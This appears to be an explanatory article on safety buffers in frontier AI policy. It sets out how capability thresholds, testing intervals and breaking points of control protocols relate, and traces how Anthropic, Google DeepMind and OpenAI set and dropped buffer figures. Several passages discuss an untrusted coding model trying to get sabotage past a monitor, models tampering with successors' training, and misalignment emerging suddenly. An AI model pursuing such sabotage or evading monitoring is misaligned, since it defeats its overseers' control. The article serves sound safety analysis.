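# Safety buffers between an AI model's tested capability and the point where control measures fail

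## What a safety buffer is and what it protects

A safety buffer is the gap a developer of advanced AI deliberately leaves between the capability at which it must act and the capability at which harm becomes possible. Developers need one because they test their models only occasionally, and the models keep improving between tests. Bridge engineers leave a similar margin between the posted weight limit and the load that would make the bridge collapse, but AI developers must also allow for capability that may grow by an unknown factor every few months.

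Suppose a company lets an AI model write, test and repair much of its internal code. The company does not fully trust the model, so a second model monitors its actions and passes anything suspicious to an engineer, and the system blocks certain actions outright. Last quarter the company paid a team of testers to try to get sabotage past these controls using the model then in service, and they failed. This month a stronger model takes over the work, and nobody yet knows how much stronger it is. The monitoring has not changed, but the evidence that it works comes from tests of the old model.

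This example resembles Anthropic's experience with its Claude models in 2026. In February the company described Claude Opus 4.6 as its most capable model and the one its staff used most. It said staff used the model heavily for coding and that its safeguards included internal monitoring. By April Anthropic described the same heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. In August it disclosed an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the description of the unreleased model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". A developer who wants a buffer has to quantify that difference in capability.

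Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relies mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4, but it also sets conditions under which the same safety argument would cover a later model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met these conditions and that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

### From measured capability to the breaking point

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Drawing out a model's full ability takes work, through prompting, tools or further training, and is called *elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what the test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), its first set of public commitments on catastrophic risk, that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a generative model can do. An evaluation therefore shows only that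 a model can do at least this much. A model's capability can also increase after the main training run through *post-training enhancements* such as fine-tuning, better tools or better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act in steps).

A *control protocol* is the set of restrictions, monitoring and review meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. In the example, it consists of the second model, the blocked actions and the engineer. Its *breaking point* is the level of model capability at which the protocol no longer keeps risk acceptable. Acceptable risk has to be defined precisely, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example a probability of catastrophe below 0.1% over the period for which the system runs. It recommends lower limits for worse outcomes, so a single protocol can have several breaking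 points. With the same model, a protocol may keep the risk of an expensive outage acceptable but already be too weak for an outcome that kills thousands.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance and below the breaking point, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Companies set these thresholds in different places. Google DeepMind sets its "Critical Capability Levels" where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In 2023, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level that worried it, and called the difference a buffer. A developer that sets its threshold where the danger begins has no buffer unless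 it gets an earlier warning from another source.

The size of a safety buffer is usually measured in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra training compute. A K-fold rise in effective compute means a model performs as well as the baseline model would if trained with K times the compute. For example, if a new training method needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance, using it with the same amount of compute as before counts as a threefold rise. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through general measures of capability, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training. These measures are convenient, but a model's ability to predict text doesn't necessarily improve at the same rate as its ability to sabotage a codebase.

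The last term is the *evaluation interval*, the growth in capability, or the time, that a developer allows between two full rounds of testing. All of these now fit on one line. Write *M* for the measured capability of the current model, *T* for the threshold and *B* for the breaking point, each in units of effective compute:

*M* < *T* < *B*

The size of the buffer is the ratio *B*/*T*. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the protocol fail at 40 units and let the company act at 10, so that the buffer is fourfold, and let the company test at every doubling. A model measured at 9 passes. By the next test it stands at 18, well past the threshold but less than halfway to the breaking point, and the company still has a factor of about 2.2 in hand while it pauses or strengthens its safeguards. Had the company tested only at every fivefold rise, the model would have reached 45 before anyone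 looked. In the worst case a model sits just under *T* at one test and has grown by the whole interval *k* at the next, so the interval has to be smaller than the buffer:

*k* < *B*/*T*

In 2023, Anthropic's buffer of six times was larger than its testing interval of four times. The part of the buffer beyond the interval must cover the elicitation gap, any post-training enhancements that arrive between tests, errors in the estimate of *B*, and the training that continues during the days or weeks of testing.

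A threshold and a testing schedule do not by themselves make a buffer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, asks developers to define at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached. It does not require them to know how far the model is from that tier, or how far beyond the tier their safeguards fail.

### Two arguments for safety

The buffer measures different things depending on why the developer thinks the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons into categories, two of which depend on capability. An *inability argument* claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with all restrictions removed. A *control argument* claims that the model could perhaps cause the harm if left alone, but cannot do so given the measures around it. In their example, a diamond may be safe from a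 robber because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability) or a grown thief in jail (control).

The two arguments call for similar tests. In both, a *red team* (people or models assigned to make safeguards fail or find routes to harm) lists strategies that could cause harm. It then designs safer stand-in tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out the real strategy. If the model still fails these tasks after being trained on them, the developer has some evidence that it can't carry out the real strategy. For a control argument, the strategies must also get past the safeguards, and the testers assume that the untrusted model is pursuing its best available plan.

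Under an inability argument, the buffer is the gap between what a model can do and what a dangerous task requires. Clymer and colleagues call it a margin of safety and suggest measuring it with easier versions of the task. If a model can manage only the second level of a graded series of cyber exercises, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that level and a real attack carried out without human help. The difficulty of the real attack depends on outside conditions, so it stays roughly constant and the developer cannot change it by accident. It does shift a little as those conditions change. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model might later need lighter safeguards if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved.

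Under a control argument, the buffer is the distance between the model's capability and the point where a particular set of safeguards fails, so this breaking point moves whenever the safeguards change. If the company in the example swaps its monitoring model for a cheaper one, or asks its engineers to read a tenth of the alerts instead of all of them, the breaking point falls even though the coding model is exactly as capable as before. A new *affordance*, meaning anything that widens what the model can do, such as permission to change live systems, can have the same effect. A better monitor raises the breaking point. A capability evaluation of the coding model would not detect any of these changes. If the company replaces both the coding model and the monitor in the same week, the capability and the breaking point have both moved, and last quarter's test covers neither.

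The control argument also depends on conditions unrelated to the untrusted model's ability. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights (the file of numbers that make up the trained model) a precondition, since a thief could run the model with every safeguard removed. Even a wide control buffer would then give no protection, and only the model's inability to cause harm would help. They also treat the monitoring model in their example as reliable, which requires a separate argument that it would behave well even where it could do otherwise.

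For some years developers could mostly avoid these complications. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, held that arguments about capability were enough while models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control. It published a template for this kind of argument, called an inability argument, based on work by Clymer and colleagues. By January 2025 researchers expected such arguments to stop working. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR said the next claim would be that the AI cannot do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". In the same article Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on control, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

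Judging by Anthropic, he was partly right. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The company expects this threshold to apply first to models used extensively inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors. Anthropic accepts that the case for safety may at first rely heavily on limits to capability, but expects it later to need some combination of restriction, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already combines arguments about capability with arguments about safeguards. Its claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. A developer that relies on both kinds of argument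 has two buffers to maintain, which can shrink for different reasons.

### The sharp left turn

So far the line assumes that capability rises by amounts a developer can roughly foresee. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that an AI system will at some point generalise far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its *alignment*, the match between its aims and those its developers intended, will not generalise along with its abilities. He called this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, but humans did not adopt that goal once they could reason in general terms, and they invented condoms. Soares argues that many different kinds of training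 teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, which draws systems towards general competence, whereas nothing comparable draws their objectives towards the ones their developers prefer. The AI might rewrite itself to become smarter, but his argument does not require this. He also expects earlier models to do well on alignment tests, which he thinks will give developers a false sense of security.

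The claim is disputed, and Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. But even if the claim is only partly right, a buffer could be too narrow for a *capability jump*, a gain between two evaluations much larger than the previous trend predicts. No new test takes place during that interval, so nobody knows that the safeguards need strengthening, and the model stays below the point where the safeguards fail only if the developer set a wide enough buffer beforehand. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment in the August *Risk Report*, where it writes that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

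The second half of Soares's claim, the loss of alignment, matters in practice even though a control argument already assumes that the model is doing its worst. If the company has overestimated the breaking point, and the coding model could in fact get sabotage past the monitor, no harm results as long as the model does not try. A sharp left turn would remove that protection at the same moment as it used up the buffer. It could also lower the breaking point, if the monitor were a copy of the new model and became unreliable too. A buffer sized only for a jump in ability might then be too narrow.

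Anyone who sets a safety buffer therefore has to work out how large it should be, how to choose that size, and what it protects against.

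## The buffers developers have set and why the numbers were dropped

Anthropic published a figure for its safety buffer in September 2023 and withdrew it thirteen months later. Google DeepMind and OpenAI never published one. Both did say how much a model could grow before they tested it again, but they later dropped those figures too. Instead of numbers, the companies now offer their judgement that a model is far enough from danger. Critics object that outsiders can't check this judgement. Anthropic replies that it had no way to support the old number.

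### The fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the American government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of the tasks in a test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the company's security measures.

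Stopping in time was difficult because a training run can pass the dangerous level before anyone has an evaluation result. Developers train models in discrete sizes, so capability increases in jumps, and a serious evaluation is slow because testers usually have to fine-tune the model first.

To prevent this, Anthropic aimed to set its early triggers low enough that a model that had just reached one would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to become dangerous. It committed to repeating the tests at every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months regardless of compute, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

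In the worst case a model only just escapes the trigger at one test and has grown fourfold by the next. What is left of the buffer is

6 / 4 = 1.5

so a further rise of only 1.5 times separates the model from the level of concern.

If training continued during testing, any gain from it used up part of that 1.5. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic gives an example of ordinary progress in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that growth takes a year, effective compute rises 1.5 times in a little over two months. If the rate of progress doubles, which Anthropic defines as an 81-fold rise in the year, the same 1.5-fold rise takes about one month. Anthropic later allowed roughly a month for a full round of testing.

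In 2023 a model counted as level 3 if fine-tuning, tools or better prompts could bring out the dangerous ability for less than 1% of the model's training cost. The threshold's definition therefore included some of the elicitation gap, so the buffer did not have to cover all of it.

The sixfold figure also limited how cautious the tests had to be. If a model set off a test, and Anthropic then concluded that the test left a buffer of more than six times and that the model was not close to level 3, it could write new tests before training resumed. Anthropic therefore needed to measure whether the buffer was too large as well as too small. It expected to revise the numbers for more dangerous models, and suggested testing at every doubling, which would have left a factor of three in the worst case, or widening the buffer.

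### Why Anthropic withdrew the figure

To call a buffer sixfold, a developer has to estimate from a test score how much more effective compute a model would need to become dangerous. Suppose the danger begins when a model can carry out a certain cyberattack unaided, and the testers set their trigger at a 50% score on easier exercises. They then have to know that a model scoring 50% would need six times the effective compute to carry out the real attack. The stronger model doesn't exist yet, so they have to extrapolate from weaker ones. If a threefold increase is actually enough, a model that scored just below the trigger will gain the ability before the next test.

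Anthropic could not make this conversion with confidence. In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This defence is reasonable while progress is smooth, but a buffer is most needed when progress stops being smooth.

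The same review listed smaller lapses. Anthropic had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. A model tested that way may look further from the trigger than it is, which would make the real buffer smaller than intended.

The new policy took effect that month and dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance for elicitation. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It still aspired to set a precise buffer. In the meantime, it would match the effort it expected from a real adversary and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results.

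Anthropic also lengthened the three-month interval to six, because under the shorter deadline its teams had tested often at the expense of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. A rushed test can miss an ability that a slower one would find, but a longer interval also gives post-training enhancements more time to accumulate. Under the old scheme, these gains had to fit within the factor of 1.5 that remained in the worst case. For example, if a company's fine-tuning and tools added a factor of 1.25 every three months, it would have stayed within that limit with quarterly tests. Over six months, the same rate gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, which is over the limit. Anthropic could not do this calculation with real figures. It wrote in the May 2025 version of the policy that it counted such gains in calendar time because it had no metric that would estimate their effect more precisely.

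The October 2024 policy also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the 2023 scheme, the board had approved particular tests in advance, and a model that stayed below the trigger could go ahead. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or prove too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

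### Distance without a number

In the May 2025 version, the buffer no longer had a number. Anthropic tested whether each model fell "sufficiently far below" the capability thresholds. It first checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing, which it defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation work. A model that met either condition went through the full assessment.

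For that assessment Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to harm and show by experiment that the model lacked the skills they required, after trying to elicit those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast, informally, whether more training or better elicitation would raise the results before the next full round. If the company could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This improved on a bare number in one respect, because uncertainty now counted against the company.

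Only a footnote discussed the size of the buffer. Anthropic said it included "headroom" in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing, and made it cross a threshold. It added that these effects were very difficult to estimate given the state of research. In the earlier inequality, *k* < *B*/*T*, the interval *k* still had a value of four, but nobody had published a value for the buffer, *B*/*T*. Another footnote let the official in charge of the policy stop training before the usual fourfold rise if a model was "just barely below the threshold". This precaution is sensible, but it works only if someone can tell that the model is that close.

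Anthropic used a different kind of early trigger for AI research. It would treat a model as below both of its thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. The gap between those tasks and a researcher's work served as the buffer. Testers can measure task length more directly than effective compute, but Anthropic did not estimate how much a model that could do those tasks would still have to improve to do a researcher's work.

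By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not rely on those assessments alone. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

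TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news article on the rewrite, gives part of Anthropic's reasoning. Models had approached the critical levels, but Anthropic could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Testers who cannot tell whether a model has crossed a critical level also cannot confirm that the model is six times below it.

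Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, relies on arguments. For each capability threshold, Anthropic describes the "strong argument" a developer should be able to make, for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic no longer lists in advance the controls future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research, which would restore a buffer of sorts, but does not define any.

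The main check is now a Risk Report every three to six months. At the ninefold yearly growth in the earlier example, effective compute triples in six months. If progress were twice as fast, it would grow ninefold in six months, more than the entire 2023 buffer. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. Neither rule defines "significantly" numerically.

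One part of the new policy does allow for forecasts. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated research as met if it observes AI doubling the pace of AI progress *or expects it to*. It used this provision in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast partly serves as a buffer, since the company responds before its current model reaches the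 threshold, but it is unknown how early Anthropic responded.

A few days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. But METR, which had seen a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement supports Anthropic's claim that precise distances can't be determined, because even reviewers with unusual access could not settle whether the models were still below the threshold. It also shows that outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that a model is below the threshold.

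### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European Union

In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised "early warning evaluations" that would leave an adequate "safety buffer" before a model reached one of its Critical Capability Levels, but it did not say how large the buffer should be. A buffer has to be larger than the testing interval, so this one had to exceed a sixfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was sixfold, so it would have left no margin at DeepMind's testing interval.

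In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced these intervals with a commitment to test regularly. It gave each early warning evaluation an "alert threshold", a result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This threshold works the same way as Anthropic's early trigger. Google DeepMind also said it might test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. The revision makes explicit that the buffer should widen as progress speeds up, but a reader cannot tell how wide it was to begin with.

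OpenAI chose a shorter interval. In its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it committed to running evaluations as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It gave no figure for a buffer. If it had used Anthropic's sixfold buffer, a twofold increase in compute between tests would have left a threefold margin. The April 2025 version of the framework has no compute multiple for triggering evaluations. It applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, so someone has to judge what is plausible before the full assessment begins.

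| Policy | Interval between tests or reports | Buffer | Left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x effective compute, and every three months | 6x (target) | 1.5x |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4x effective compute, or six months | "Sufficiently far below" | Unknown |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | No figure | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x effective compute, and every three months | "Adequate" | Unknown |
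| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular testing | Undefined | Unknown |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x effective compute, or a major breakthrough | No figure | Unknown |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also requires a margin but gives no number. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must incorporate a "safety margin" that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". They must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off.

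Those allowances cover most of what Anthropic's 1.5 buffer had to cover, as well as failure of the safeguards themselves, which it did not. The code also requires companies to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable, so a regulator can question their reasoning. But one company could choose a factor of two and another a factor of ten, and both could claim to comply.

### Numbers against judgement

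Critics mainly complain that nobody can check a buffer of unstated size. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new policy rests on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. He concludes that only trust remains, and he calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expects Anthropic to do mostly what it believes is right, and he values the regular Risk Reports, but he objects that little in the text would bind the company if its judgement proved wrong.

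Anthropic's own review of 2024 is good evidence for this view. The company could report that it had missed a deadline by three days, and that one set of tests had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it had specified both the deadline and the size of the buffer. A similar lapse under the May 2025 wording would be much harder to identify, because a company can believe in good faith that almost any distance is sufficient.

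Critics also object that Anthropic redefined its thresholds as its models came near them, and much in the record supports this. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic revised its policy eight times, and six of those revisions changed the wording of at least one threshold. In 2023, the policy required level 3 safeguards if a model showed early signs of self-replication. A year later, Anthropic turned that threshold into a checkpoint that required only further testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that abilities at that level needed the stronger safeguards.

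The July 2026 revision is a subtler case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed this year from a ninefold rise in effective compute to a threefold one, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Anthropic would count this as AI doubling the rate of progress from what it would have been otherwise. The revised threshold would still not be met, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend will probably continue rather than accelerate. It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has proved difficult to define.

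Not every change favoured Anthropic. The 2024 revision that relaxed the self-replication threshold also added one for AI research, and in November 2026 the company declared a threshold met when it could have cited its current model as a reason to wait. The thresholds changed often, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether a given change was justified, but the record does not show that the company moved a threshold whenever a model approached it.

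If a developer doubles its threshold *T* while the breaking point *B* stays the same, a sixfold buffer becomes threefold. If the developer has learned that *B* is twice as high as it thought, it can double *T* and keep the whole buffer. Anthropic's explanation of the self-replication change fits the second case, because Anthropic says the danger was further off than it had believed. That may well be right, but without a published estimate of where the danger lies, outsiders can't tell whether the change corrected an error or weakened a safeguard.

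One argument for dropping the number is that a buffer of "6x" sounds like an engineering tolerance, so readers will assume that someone measured it. If nobody did, the figure gives false confidence to the public and possibly to the company's own board. The deadlines attached to the number also led to hurried testing. Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the 2026 rewrite, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In the same post, Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on those commitments, and that breaking them makes future coordination between companies and governments harder.

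Anthropic also justified the rewrite by arguing that if one company paused while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't justify withholding the size of the buffer. A company could publish its best estimate of the buffer without committing in advance to what it would do once the buffer is used up.

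Anthropic was right to drop the sixfold figure because, as it said, it had no method that could establish the number. METR's disagreement with it two years later suggests that the measurement was still difficult. But a company that can't support a single number could still publish a range. It could say that it believes a model is between three and fifteen times below a threshold, explain why, and show which end of the range its testing interval relies on. The May 2025 policy already required informal forecasts of how a model would perform by the next full round of tests. If a company published such forecasts, outsiders could compare them with what the next model did, and after several rounds they would know how far to trust the company's judgement.

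Some newer measures use numbers again, but in days rather than multiples of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out further safety measures the company was taking, including a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. An auditor with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited 14 days, but nobody could check whether it had kept a sixfold buffer. However, the wait is the same length whether the new model is far below the breaking point or almost at it.

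## Measuring how capable the model is now and how fast that changes

To match any waiting period to the danger, a company has to know how far the new model is from the breaking point. It needs to measure the model's current capability, *M*, on a scale that reaches the breaking point, and estimate how fast *M* is rising. Developers and evaluators use four kinds of scale. A developer that states its buffer on one scale and tests its model on another has to convert between them, and none of the conversions is reliable.

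| Scale | Example of a buffer on this scale | What the scale misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Act when the model is six times below the danger | Most gains made after pretraining |
| Calendar time | Act six months before the forecast date of the danger | Changes in the rate of progress |
| Task length | Act at 8-hour tasks if the danger begins at 40-hour tasks | Reliability, and skills outside the test tasks |
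| Test scores | Act at 50% on an easier version of the dangerous task | The distance left between the score and the danger |

Effective compute suits *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets from fields relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Developers can measure it during training more easily than they can use any other scale. But a fourfold rise averaged over several fields may hide a much larger gain in one of them. Gains made after pretraining also have no agreed value in effective compute, so Anthropic counted those in months.

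Calendar time is easy to apply because it requires no measurement of the model, but six months in which a company discovers a new training method count the same as six months in which it only improves its prompts.

Task length is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*. A simple version of the curve it fits is

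P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 12 hours and set β to 1 for illustration. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. It also has a one-in-ten chance on tasks of 108 hours. An employer cares about the first two figures, but the last may matter more for safety, because someone attempting serious harm may be able to try repeatedly. The time horizon also says little about skills that the tasks do not require, such as laboratory work.

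Scores on well-chosen tests are the measure most closely tied to the harm itself. But equal gains in score may not reflect equal progress, since a rise from 50% to 60% may take much less progress than a rise from 85% to 95%. Scores also have a ceiling, so a model at 100% could be slightly or vastly better than the test required. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, reduces these problems by combining many tests of different difficulty into one number, which can keep rising after models reach the top score on individual tests. Like effective compute, though, the index averages over skills.

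### From compute to months

A developer that states its buffer in effective compute still has to know how many months it will last. If effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, a rise by a factor *K* takes

*t* = 12 × ln *K* / ln *G* months

In the example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the factor *G* is 9. Doubling the rate of progress squares *G* to 81 and halves every duration.

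| Rise in effective compute | Time at 9x a year | Time at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (what remained of the 2023 buffer in the worst case) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 2x | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x (the 2023 testing interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 6x (the full 2023 buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A developer can also use these conversions to work out which of its testing triggers will come first. Anthropic's May 2025 policy has two triggers, a fourfold rise in compute and the passage of six months. If compute grows 9x a year, a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months, so the six-month trigger comes first. The compute trigger comes first only if growth exceeds 16x a year, or fourfold every six months.

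The 9x rate includes only training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If post-training enhancements also doubled a model's effective compute every year, the combined rate would be 18x, and a sixfold buffer would last 7.4 months instead of 9.8.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the doubled rate may be closer to the truth. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, after an investigation inside Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with less confidence, to AI doing AI research. Across that interval, a sixfold buffer in the 9x example would last between 3.3 and 7.5 months, and the remaining factor of 1.5 would last between three and seven weeks. The calculation is rough because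 it applies a speed-up in general capabilities to effective compute, and because the 9x figure was only an illustration.

The estimate also depended on which models it included. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Outsiders who estimate how long a buffer will last may therefore use a rate that is too slow.

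### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers report one measure of pretraining progress and base common limits on it. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a very large predictor of text, and that later techniques mainly harness that ability. He published OpenAI's results even though they would reveal its progress to competitors.

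The measure works as follows. A model reads a text that developers kept out of its training data, and before each *token* (a word or part of a word) it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has *N* tokens, the *loss* is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss *L*, expresses the same result as a number of choices. A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were picking among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2.

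OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could productively use *chain-of-thought* reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before answering. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki said a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. He expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

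He wants developers to agree on a limit, stated in perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring. The limit would be a capability threshold shared across the industry. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

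Loss is practical for managing a buffer because developers can measure it continuously during pretraining and don't have to elicit the model's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

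Loss is much less useful for locating the breaking point, *B*. Pachocki acknowledged that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a sharper comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". A developer can therefore know *M* to three decimal places in units of loss and still have no idea what value to give *B*.

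Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, that is the difference between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves open mathematical problems, but here it comes entirely from how the text was split. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared text, and Pachocki believes that developers who want to be transparent can find a method of this kind.

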